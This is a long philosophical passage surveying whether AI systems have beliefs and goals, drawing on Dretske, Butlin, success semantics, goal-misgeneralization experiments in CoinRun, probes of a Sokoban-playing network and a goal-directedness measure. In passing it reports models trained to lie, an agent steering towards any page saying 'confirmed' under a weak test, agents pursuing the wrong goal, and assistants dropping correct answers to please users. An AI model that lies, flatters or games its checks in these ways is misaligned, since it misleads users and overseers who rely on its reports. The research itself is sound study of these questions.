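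Simply asking a model whether its statements are truthful may also help. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in 2025 that models could often classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies that engineers had trained them to tell. Given a random lie and a random truthful statement, this method would on average rank them correctly 82% of the time, or 88% if the model had extra honesty training. But the engineers hadn't trained these models to defend their lies consistently in new contexts, and a model with that training might be much harder to catch.

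### Reading attitudes off a network

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious program, which he calls *propositional interpretability*. Its central challenge is "thought logging", or building a system that records a network's most relevant attitudes over time. For the flight-booking agent, the log might show that the agent believes a seat to Canberra is available, assigns a probability of 0.3 to the price falling tomorrow, and intends to buy a ticket now. Chalmers says existing work hardly deals with attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

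The log would have to distinguish "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is the largest city" from "Sydney is the capital and Canberra is the largest city", which uses the same concepts. Millière and Buckner describe research by Feng and Steinhardt which found that language models can add a kind of label to the vectors for things and their properties, so that matching labels show which property belongs to which thing. A log could use these labels to distinguish the two claims, but it would still have to show whether the model believed either one.

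The probabilities in the log would also be hard to get. Keeling and Street, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, think that none of the usual methods is reliable. A model's stated confidence varies because the program that produces its text picks words partly at random. The consistency of its answers across attempts depends on settings the user controls. Its output probabilities are for words rather than claims. For example, the assistant might give "Canberra" a probability of only 0.6 because it is likely to begin its answer with "The".

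Chalmers allows the log to include *generalised* propositional attitudes, which need not be mental states. A thermostat, for example, might represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This lets researchers study a system's models and goals without first settling whether it has a mind. But if a thermostat qualifies, finding such attitudes in a network doesn't show that the network has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

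### Stored beliefs, active beliefs and changing one's mind

Philosophers call a belief *dispositional* when it is stored, as when a person keeps it while asleep, and *occurrent* when it is active. Chalmers places stored states in a network's weights and active ones in its activations, as do Goldstein and Levinstein.

This distinction complicates Goldstein and Levinstein's reply to the argument based on Helton's condition that beliefs must be revisable. Learning within a conversation changes only the activations, so they suggest that the argument may allow models to have active beliefs but no stored ones. In that case, the weights would contain representations that guide what the model infers and does but aren't beliefs, because evidence in a conversation can't change them.

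This would mean that the assistant's judgment that Canberra is the capital is a belief but the lasting state that produced it is not, which would be strange. A woman with a form of amnesia that prevents her from forming new long-term memories can change her mind for a few minutes, but then she forgets why. Most people would still say that she has stored beliefs about the town where she grew up. If she does, being able to revise a belief permanently isn't necessary for having it. A defender of Helton could answer that the woman was once able to revise those beliefs. But the assistant's weights also changed in response to text during training, so it isn't clear that this answer excludes the assistant.

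Evidence that models learn within a conversation may not show that they can change their minds. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a user who gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asks about Marie Curie. Models often do better with such examples than without them. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Xie and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that infers the hidden concept behind a set of examples, and found that GPT-2 learned quickly and improved as it saw more of them. But Einstein's nationality is no evidence about Curie's. The examples show the model what kind of answer the user wants, whereas Helton's condition requires it to give up a claim when the evidence goes against it.

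A better test would use counter-evidence. On the standard account of learning, a person who learns E should replace her old probabilities with those she previously had *given* E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 1% that Parliament has moved to Perth, and a user says that it has. If users are 30 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the probability should rise to about 23%. An assistant that calls Perth the capital for the rest of the conversation goes much further than the evidence supports. It may be very gullible and believe that Parliament has moved, or it may only be supposing so because the user seems to want it to.

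Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief-like state must meet any condition on how it changes over time. But Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that an internal state is a belief if it doesn't guide behavior stably across prompts. If the assistant names Perth to one user and Canberra to the next, it could have two short-lived beliefs based on different evidence, or one stored belief about Canberra that it sets aside when a user disagrees.

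The flight-booking agent's actions would help to show whether it has formed a belief or is only going along with what it was told. Suppose someone mentions that Parliament has moved to Perth and later asks for a ticket to the capital. If the agent buys a ticket to Perth, its new state is guiding action as a belief would. If it repeats that the capital is Perth but buys a ticket to Canberra, it was probably only going along.

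## What it takes to have a goal

If the booking agent hears that Parliament has moved to Perth and buys a ticket there, the purchase is evidence about its beliefs only if it wants a ticket to the capital. An agent that wanted to agree with whoever spoke to it last might buy the same ticket while still believing that Parliament is in Canberra. Most tests for belief rely on a similar assumption about goals, but people use the word "goal" for several different things.

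### Four things people call a system's goal

Suppose a travel company trains the booking agent, and a customer asks it for the cheapest flight to the capital of Australia. "The agent's goal" could mean any of these:

- what the designers want, such as satisfied customers
- the objective used in training, which gives a reward of 1 if a test finds a valid ticket at the end
- the task stated in the prompt, which is to find the cheapest flight to Canberra
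- a state inside the agent that steers its behavior towards some outcome.

All four can differ. For example, an agent trained with a weak test may steer towards any page that says "confirmed", regardless of what the company hoped for or what the customer asked for.

Only the steering state is a candidate for a desire. The designers' wants are states of the designers, not of the agent. The training objective is a formula in a program that usually isn't running when customers use the agent. It helps explain how the agent came to be as it is, but the agent doesn't now have it. The prompt affects the agent during use, but an agent can process a request without adopting it as a goal, as a shop assistant can understand a request for free socks without wanting to grant it.

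The steering state needn't be a separate part of the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Such a disposition could depend on millions of weights at once and still be a fact about the agent.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) seems to take a different view of prompts. It discusses characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each run by a program that stores sentences in a memory file and uses a language model to make plans from them. One character's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The paper identifies a sentence in the memory file as the best candidate for the character's desire.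 But the sentence qualifies because the program keeps it and uses it in planning. It is an internal state of the whole system, though it is only a prompt to the language model inside.

Some states that steer behavior aren't desires. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and gets so nervous that she serves that way. Her belief disposes her to double-fault, but she doesn't want to. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can exclude this case because they define desires as states whose *function* is to produce certain results, and producing double faults is not the function of her belief.

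### Dretske on learned control

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tried to show how learning could give beliefs and desires control over what an animal does. He distinguished *triggering* causes from *structuring* causes. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the triggering cause is a fall in temperature. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat turn on the heating rather than another appliance, and it could be work an electrician did years ago. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the programming is a structuring cause.

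Dretske thought that reasons are structuring causes. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks his account of action into three conditions:

1. An internal state R correlates with some feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

A bird pecks at a red pellet and finds it good to eat. Its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking. The bird would not have formed the connection if the state had occurred at random, so what the state indicates helps explain why it now causes pecking. Dretske concluded that the state has become something like a belief that a red pellet is there.

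Dretske identified a "pure desire" for a result with the tendency to form such connections when behavior leads to that result (Ludwig 1993, *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*). If pecking becomes more likely because it gets the bird food, the bird has a pure desire for food.

This fits the booking agent quite well while it is training. A state that correlates with available seats comes to cause purchases, because purchases made in that state lead to reward. But when engineers freeze the weights, the agent no longer tends to form new connections. By this definition the pure desire is then gone, though the agent keeps buying tickets as before. Dretske could say that the earlier desire still explains the purchases, but people normally explain a purchase by what the buyer wants now. Ludwig makes a similar objection about people. If you became convinced someone had existed for only five minutes,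 you would still explain his behavior by his reasons, though he would have almost no learning history.

Ludwig also argues that no single type of behavior goes with a given belief. Someone who believes you have insulted him may insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Similarly, the agent's state for an available seat might lead it to buy a ticket for one customer and to tell another that there is no hurry. If learning connected an internal state to only one type of movement, the state's content would explain only that movement.

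His deeper objection is that content comes too late to give a state control over behavior. On Dretske's account, a state gets its content by coming to control behavior because of what it indicated. By the time it has the content, it already controls the behavior, and it got that control from the earlier correlation.

### Butlin's argument

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training gave it patterns of activation that correlate with pictures of pandas, and connected those patterns to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

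What AlexNet lacks, Butlin argues, is any sensitivity to the *instrumental value* of its outputs, which is their tendency to lead to later success. His argument has three premises:

1. A system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.
2. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value.
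3. Supervised learning, in which the feedback is the correct output for each input, is not.

He concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. He then defines having a goal so that all agents, and nothing else, have goals.

The second premise is easiest to see in Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

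R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose that γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. The agent buys a ticket and gets a reward of 1. The error is 1, so the estimate for buying rises to 0.5. On its next attempt, the agent opens the airline's website, which gives no reward but makes buying possible. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for opening the website rises to 0.225. The agent will come to open the website because it can then buy a ticket.

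Other kinds of reinforcement learning achieve this without estimating the value of each next situation. In one that Butlin discusses, the system just records how much total reward followed each action. But he excludes "bandit" problems, where a system learns which of several levers gives the most reward and its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

Butlin supports the third premise by pointing out that AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Its training method couldn't detect such an effect even if there were one.

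The first premise is more controversial. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be necessary, when evolution or design could connect the same states to the same behavior. Butlin replies that without this requirement plants and thermostats would count as agents, but he admits that more needs to be said and largely grants Dretske the point. The premise also implies that two systems could behave identically even though only one is an agent. Suppose engineers record everything the booking agent does and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy opens the website and buys the ticket, but its training rewarded it only for matching the recording. Butlin accepts that the copy isn't an agent. He also accepts that Swampman isn't an agent at first, and that a frozen system is still an agent because the right kind of learning explains its outputs.

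He is equally strict about the predictor. In pretraining, its guess about one word doesn't change which word comes next, so it can't learn to choose words for what they make possible later. When people use it to write whole paragraphs, its outputs become its inputs, but it was never trained on the effects of its outputs on later inputs.

Reinforcement learning can then turn the predictor into an assistant. Butlin says that to have a goal, a system that produces language must have had training in which its outputs affected later inputs, and must have a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Whether the assistant's training meets these conditions depends on what we count as one output. If each word is an output, each word affects the next input, and a rating of the finished reply evaluates the sequence. The assistant could learn to define a term early because this helps it give a better explanation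 later. If the whole reply is one output, and training ends each exchange there, the problem looks more like choosing a lever. Treating each word as an output seems right, because the network produces text one word at a time. But any goal this gives the assistant concerns only the reply it is writing, unless training also rewards it for how longer conversations turn out.

Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of what they do. An assistant trained with a little reinforcement learning may be an agent only to a small extent, because pretraining still explains most of its choices. The booking agent, which takes thirty actions and then gets one reward, is a much clearer case, even if both started as the same predictor.

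Butlin's account describes a standard that applies to a whole system. He says it is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system could be subject to this standard without any internal state that represents what it is trying to achieve. So even if Butlin is right, a representationalist would still have to look for such a state to determine whether the system has a desire.

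### Success semantics

Another approach explains the content of beliefs by what would make actions succeed. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990. Whyte held that a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the action it causes fulfils the desire behind that action (Shojaeenejad 2017, *Success Semantics*). Suppose the booking agent wants a ticket to the capital and buys one to Canberra. The purchase is sure to fulfil the desire only if Canberra is the capital, so that is what the agent believes. If the condition doesn't hold, the belief is false, so the account easily explains misrepresentation. It also doesn't require a history, so the assistant's random duplicate could have beliefs.

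One true belief rarely guarantees success. If I believe there is a bakery nearby and go there for bread, I will succeed only if it is open and I have money. Whyte therefore starts with whole sets of beliefs, then works out each belief's content from what is common to all the sets it could belong to. But even a whole set of true beliefs may not guarantee success. A woman who goes home to use her laptop may be right about where it is, but fail because an electrical fault has destroyed it. Whyte replies that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. His critics answer that people often act when they aren't sure of this. Bence Nanay suggests requiring only that a true belief make success more probable.

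A more serious problem is that we can't use the account to identify an agent's beliefs unless we already know what the agent wants. Suppose an agent buys a ticket to Canberra. If it wants a ticket to the capital, the account implies that it believes Canberra is the capital. If it wants a ticket to the largest city, the account implies that it believes Canberra is the largest city. We can't solve this by defining a desire as being for whatever the agent's actions would bring about if its beliefs were true, because that explains desires by beliefs and beliefs by desires.

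Whyte tried to avoid the circle by starting with simple desires. On his account, a simple desire is for whatever ends it and reinforces the behavior that led to its ending. Eating chocolate ends a craving for chocolate and makes you more likely to do the same thing next time. But a fake that tasted and felt exactly like chocolate would do this too, although the craving was for chocolate. To solve this, Shojaeenejad starts with desires for experiences, such as a chocolatey taste, which the fake does satisfy, and then builds up to more complex beliefs and desires. This may work for people, but it doesn't help with a network unless the network has experiences.

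Success semantics is therefore hard to apply to the predictor. On this theory, if the predictor has no desires, it has no beliefs either. If we stipulate that it wants to predict the next word, then its prediction of "Canberra" succeeds whenever the next word is "Canberra", whatever the capital is. Its belief would then be about the text.

### The coin on the far right

Experiments on simple video games show how hard it is to say what goal a trained agent has. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored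 it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. But what did it want before the coin moved? Its behavior in training can't settle the question. By Bayes' theorem:

P(coin | run) / P(right | run) = [P(run | coin) / P(run | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

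"Coin" and "right" are the hypotheses that the agent wanted the coin and that it wanted to reach the right end. An agent with either goal would behave the same way in every training level, so the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1, and watching a million runs through those levels wouldn't change the odds.

The answer also differs between parts of the system. The *actor* picks the moves, while the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and these estimates guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

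The theories covered so far imply different things about what the agent wanted. None of them was designed for this case, so the table gives the most natural application of each.

| Account | What the agent wanted before the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone | No single answer | The coin and the right end always went together |
| Structure alone | No single answer | A map of the level would serve either goal |
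| Asymmetric dependence | Not the coin | Moving the coin doesn't change where the agent runs |
| Millikan's theory | The coin | Running right lasted because it got coins |
| Buckner's theory | Depends on the levels it would go on to learn from | Only levels with the coin elsewhere would correct it |
| Butlin's account | Reward, which only the coin provided | Training selected moves for their contribution to reward |
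| Action-based theory of desire | The right end | It was already disposed to run past a coin elsewhere |

Theories that identify desires with states of a reward system also disagree about what the agent wanted. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to desire something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward when one receives it. On their view the agent wanted the coin, provided that the game's scoring program counts as part of the agent. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) instead identifies desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding. The critic makes these predictions, so on this view the agent wanted to reach the wall.

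If the agent wanted the coin, it wanted the coin even while running straight past it. This is possible, since Millikan says that a frog's signal means food even when the frog is snapping at a pellet, and people sometimes walk past the thing they are looking for. But it would mean that the agent had the right goal and lacked the knowledge or skill to achieve it, which is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues concluded. Their description is more useful for predicting what the agent will do in a new level. It also seems more accurate in the sense of "goal" that matters for desire, because nothing about the coin was guiding the agent.

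But a choice in a new situation doesn't always reveal an earlier desire. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A woman who always orders lemon tart might choose lemon cake over apple tart when the lemon tart has run out, but that doesn't show she only ever wanted lemon. The agent may have wanted a yellow line and taken the closest option, or there may have been no fact about whether color or shape mattered more until it had to choose.

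How to fix a failing agent depends on whether it has the wrong goal or lacks skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Improving the first model should help if the agent fails because it predicts badly, but it could make things worse if the second model is biased, because the agent will pursue the wrong outcome more competently. The paper also reports a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early assistant, was pursuing the wrong outcome when it gave competent answers to questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes.

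In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to go for a moved coin if just 2% of their training levels had coins in random places. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines what happens when such levels are rare. Suppose the coin is moved in one level in 1,000. An agent that ignores the moved coin loses 10 points in that level but only 0.01 on average across all levels, so training for a high average hardly penalises it. Training can instead minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. The full 10 points then count. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to minimising the largest expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't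 always find the ideal solution.

Levels like these also help the theories that appeal to history. When some levels place the coin away from the right end, only a tendency to go for the coin gets the reward in every level.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Looking inside an agent can show what guides its behavior. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a separate model for predicting the results of its moves.

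The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from the network's activations: whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their outputs usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to change them when a route was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

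Then they tried to change the plans. They designed 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200, the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200, for pushing a box to its target. The player normally took the short route. The researchers added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as one the player would never use and to direct the player towards the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the player solved the puzzle by the long route.

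| Edit at the last layer | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Change the player's route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Change the box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

At the first layer, edits to the box's route worked only 56.2% of the time, against 31.5% for random vectors.

These states look more like intentions than beliefs. Someone who believes she will walk home by the river gives up that belief when she finds herself on the main road, but someone who *intends* to walk by the river turns round. After the edits, the player changed its route to match the state. But the researchers repeated the edit to the short route at every step, so even if the network had been treating that part of the plan as a prediction, it had little chance to correct it.

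A plan is also different from the goal it serves. The player still got the boxes onto the targets when it had to take a longer route, as something with a goal should. The distinction also applies to language models that plan. When Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line, those features represent how the line will end, but they don't show whether the model wants the poem to rhyme. Butlin allows that even a pretrained model could look ahead to later words, but he doesn't count this as agency if it is only a way of predicting the next word.

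Finding the goal itself would take a different edit. Suppose researchers changed the state that marks a square as a target, and the Sokoban-playing network began pushing boxes to another square. The edit might have changed what the network wants, or only where it believes the target is. A changed belief should also affect anything else the network uses that information for, such as its estimate of how close it is to finishing. If the edit changed a desire instead, the network should still represent the old square as the target while pushing the boxes somewhere else.

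## Beliefs and goals read off behaviour

On Butlin's account, a network that learned only to imitate the booking agent isn't an agent, because it learned in the wrong way. Other philosophers would say that the copy has the same beliefs and goals as the original if it would behave the same way in every situation. On their views, what a system believes and desires depends on its behavior and little or nothing else. What it would do in situations that never arise counts as much as what it actually does.

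### Four versions of the idea

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for making predictions. Someone playing chess against a computer can't work out its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but she can often guess the move by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". As a definition, this gives a condition that is both constitutive and sufficient. The word "usefully" excludes objects such as lecterns. We could say that a lectern believes it is in the best spot in the lecture hall and wants to stay there, but this wouldn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already know it will stay put.

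List prefers to treat this kind of predictability as evidence. If we can't explain a system well without mentioning its goals, that is a good reason to think it has goals. But having goals doesn't consist in being predictable in this way, just as being able to drive doesn't consist in having a driving licence. A system could also be predictable in this way and still lack goals.

Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire as a pair in 1984, in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote. In simplified form:

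- Desiring P consists in being disposed to do things that would help make P true, provided that one's beliefs were correct.
- Believing P consists in being disposed to do things that would help get one what one desires, provided that P and one's other beliefs were correct.

These definitions also offer conditions that are both constitutive and sufficient. But they are circular in the same way as success semantics, so more than one combination of beliefs and desires may fit a system's behavior. Suppose the booking agent presses "buy". It may want a ticket and believe that the button buys one, or it may want to avoid tickets and believe that the button cancels them. If a ticket arrives and the agent keeps pressing the button for other customers, we can keep the second interpretation by adding another false belief, such as that the ticket is a cancellation notice. The definitions allow us to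 keep adding such beliefs indefinitely.

Donald Davidson held that an interpreter can attribute beliefs to a system only if the interpreter finds it largely rational and takes most of its beliefs to be true. Suppose an assistant claims that Parliament meets in the capital, that the capital is Canberra, and that Parliament meets in Sydney. We can treat one of these claims as a mistake. But if everything it said were this inconsistent, there would be no fact about what it believed. On Davidson's view, then, overall rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs, but it isn't sufficient. He thought Swampman meant nothing by his words, even though Swampman behaved exactly as Davidson would have.

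Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever is going on in one's brain. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed, other things being equal, to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. Someone with this belief might still keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel says that these dispositions constitute the belief, rather than merely correlating with it.

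The dispositions that make up belief on his view include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so behavior alone isn't sufficient. Something that behaved like a believer but experienced nothing would be an in-between case at best. Because we may never agree about which machines are conscious, he proposes a second concept that leaves experience out, which he writes as "belief" with an asterisk. The rest of this section calls it *behavioral belief*.

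### Everything maximises something

Suppose someone tosses a coin three times and it lands heads, tails, tails. There are eight possible sequences. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to the other seven:

U(heads, tails, tails) = 1

U(any other sequence) = 0

Suppose we flip a coin several times and then define a utility function U that assigns 1 to the resulting sequence and 0 to every other sequence. The coin has maximised U. If it had landed differently, we would have assigned the 1 to a different sequence. We can define such a function for any system's behaviour, so maximising some utility function can't be sufficient for having a goal.

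One way to block the trick is to demand simplicity. Stating U requires listing what the coin did, which for thirty tosses takes thirty bits, the same number needed to record the tosses. "It wants a valid ticket" is much shorter than a list of the thirty actions the booking agent took, and it also covers the agent's bookings to Perth and Hobart. But simplicity is not a fixed standard on its own, because a description that is short in one language can be long in another.

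Another way is to require predictions about new cases. U implies nothing about the fourth toss, because we could extend it to reward either heads or tails. But if the booking agent wants a ticket, we can expect it to try another website when the first one is down.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They compare what a system does with what a range of model agents would do if they were pursuing the utility function U. The set Π_U contains one model for each level of success at U, and each model is as random as it can be at that level. The score for a system with policy π is:

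MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the decision can depend on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when the model gave a high probability to what the system did. The second is the score for guessing at random. So MEG measures how much better the best model of something pursuing U predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

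Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model assigns that move a probability of 80%. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the score for random guessing, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The table includes some other mice and a second possible goal, with scores calculated from the same formula.

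| What the mouse does | Score for getting the cheese | Score for going left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The last mouse scores high for cheese because the unsigned measure reflects only how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would distinguish avoiding cheese from seeking it.

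If we may choose any utility function over a system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the top score for goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where a mouse ends up. They point out that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore not be very insightful. To learn about an assistant's goals, we would need to score it on something beyond its text, such as whether the user ends up knowing the capital of Australia.

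They also tried the measure in a small grid world and made the goal easier by enlarging the target area. The best policy's score for reaching the target fell, because more policies would have done well by luck. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so closely resembled an agent that wanted only those squares.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this sort of problem is general. They ask whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a certain margin, and whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also imagine a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so wandering at random is a perfect strategy for reaching it. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't objective, and that a measure of it shows only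 how well a formal model fits a system.

The black hole isn't much of a problem if nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, because its score is then 0. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and such a case provides none. The question of how finely to describe a goal is harder, but it arises for people too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine someone who says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket, but he clearly doesn't believe it is at the office. Likewise, there can be a real difference between wanting cheese and wanting to go left even if there is no fact about whether the mouse would accept cream cheese.

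In practice, the score depends on the situations in which we measure it. In CoinRun, for example, the agent would have scored equally well for both possible goals until the researchers moved the coin. So with a formal measure, we still need to test systems in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the measure may be intractable to compute for large systems.

### The machine with a lookup table

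In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation up to a certain length and written a sensible next line for each. The machine finds the conversation so far and prints the next line. Its remarks about Canberra are consistent with its remarks about Parliament only because the programmers made them consistent. If the right behaviour is sufficient for belief, this machine has beliefs, even though all it does is look up replies.

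A common reply is that nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ left. Smith and colleagues note that storing GPT-3's outputs for all possible inputs would take far more bits than there are atoms.

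This reply doesn't rescue the claim that behavior is strictly sufficient for belief. That claim means that nothing *could* behave in the right way without believing, and a machine too big for the universe is still possible in that sense. Schwitzgebel accepts this about a similar case, an entity of solid balsa wood that always acts like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. He says that it presumably couldn't exist, but that what matters is whether we can coherently conceive of it, and that behaviorism implies it would have the belief. Anyone who treats Dennett's definition as a constitutive claim must either accept that the lookup table has beliefs or add a condition about what happens inside it. Schwitzgebel's own view avoids this consequence if the table has no experiences. List can say that the table's conversation would be misleading evidence.

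The reply works much better as a defense of behavior *as evidence*. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights holds about 10¹¹ bits, while there are 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings from that vocabulary. If the network gives good answers to a wide range of questions that nobody has asked before, it can't be looking up every answer in a table. It could still be combining stored answers with rules of thumb, and Smith and colleagues allow for strategies that are "more-or-less blockheaded".

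### Stable facts and unstable goals

Schwitzgebel suggests that a language model with a behavioral belief that P would consistently assert P when asked and bring it up where relevant. It would rarely deny P or claim not to know, and it would draw the obvious conclusions from P. It would keep doing all this unless given evidence against P.

He thinks the models of early 2025 didn't generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles above eggs and sometimes did the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and thought this was probably enough for behavioral belief. Newer models probably give stable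 answers to a different set of questions. He doesn't expect a sharp line between stable and unstable answers. The assistant could have a behavioral belief about Canberra and none about the headquarters of a tiny company.

Goals are harder to read off behaviour, because we usually infer them from actions and beliefs together. Smith and colleagues point out that with animals we can start from a few safe guesses about what they want, such as food and safety. With a language model we are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. A chatbot also takes few actions other than making statements, so we have little to check those statements against.

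Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of goals in experiments by Mei and colleagues on the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to propose more generous splits after it had played the player who accepts or refuses. Agents that write software are better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code in several files, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. It is very natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent is trying to do and what state it takes the code to be in.

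Goldstein and Levinstein object that such an agent gets its goals from the user's prompt, which they think makes the goals we attribute to it parasitic on the instructions. But a taxi driver also gets his destination from the passenger, and during the journey he really is trying to get there. Stalnaker's definition of desire sets no condition on where a desire comes from. It matters more whether the agent keeps pursuing the goal when the obvious way to achieve it fails.

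Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Suppose the booking agent finds the cheapest flight when a customer asks for "the cheapest flight", but picks a more expensive one when she asks for "the lowest fare". A desire for a cheap ticket explains the first choice but not the second. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible responses. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own desires. The other is to say that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs, some of which are lies.

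The second response risks repeating the coin trick, because almost any output can look like an attempt to please somebody. Attributing the goal of pleasing the user explains the agent's behaviour only if it lets us predict something in advance, for example that the agent will change a correct answer when the user seems disappointed but not when she merely rephrases the question. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for tests of how well models' strategies survive changes in the prompt.

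### Starting from what ChatGPT obviously does

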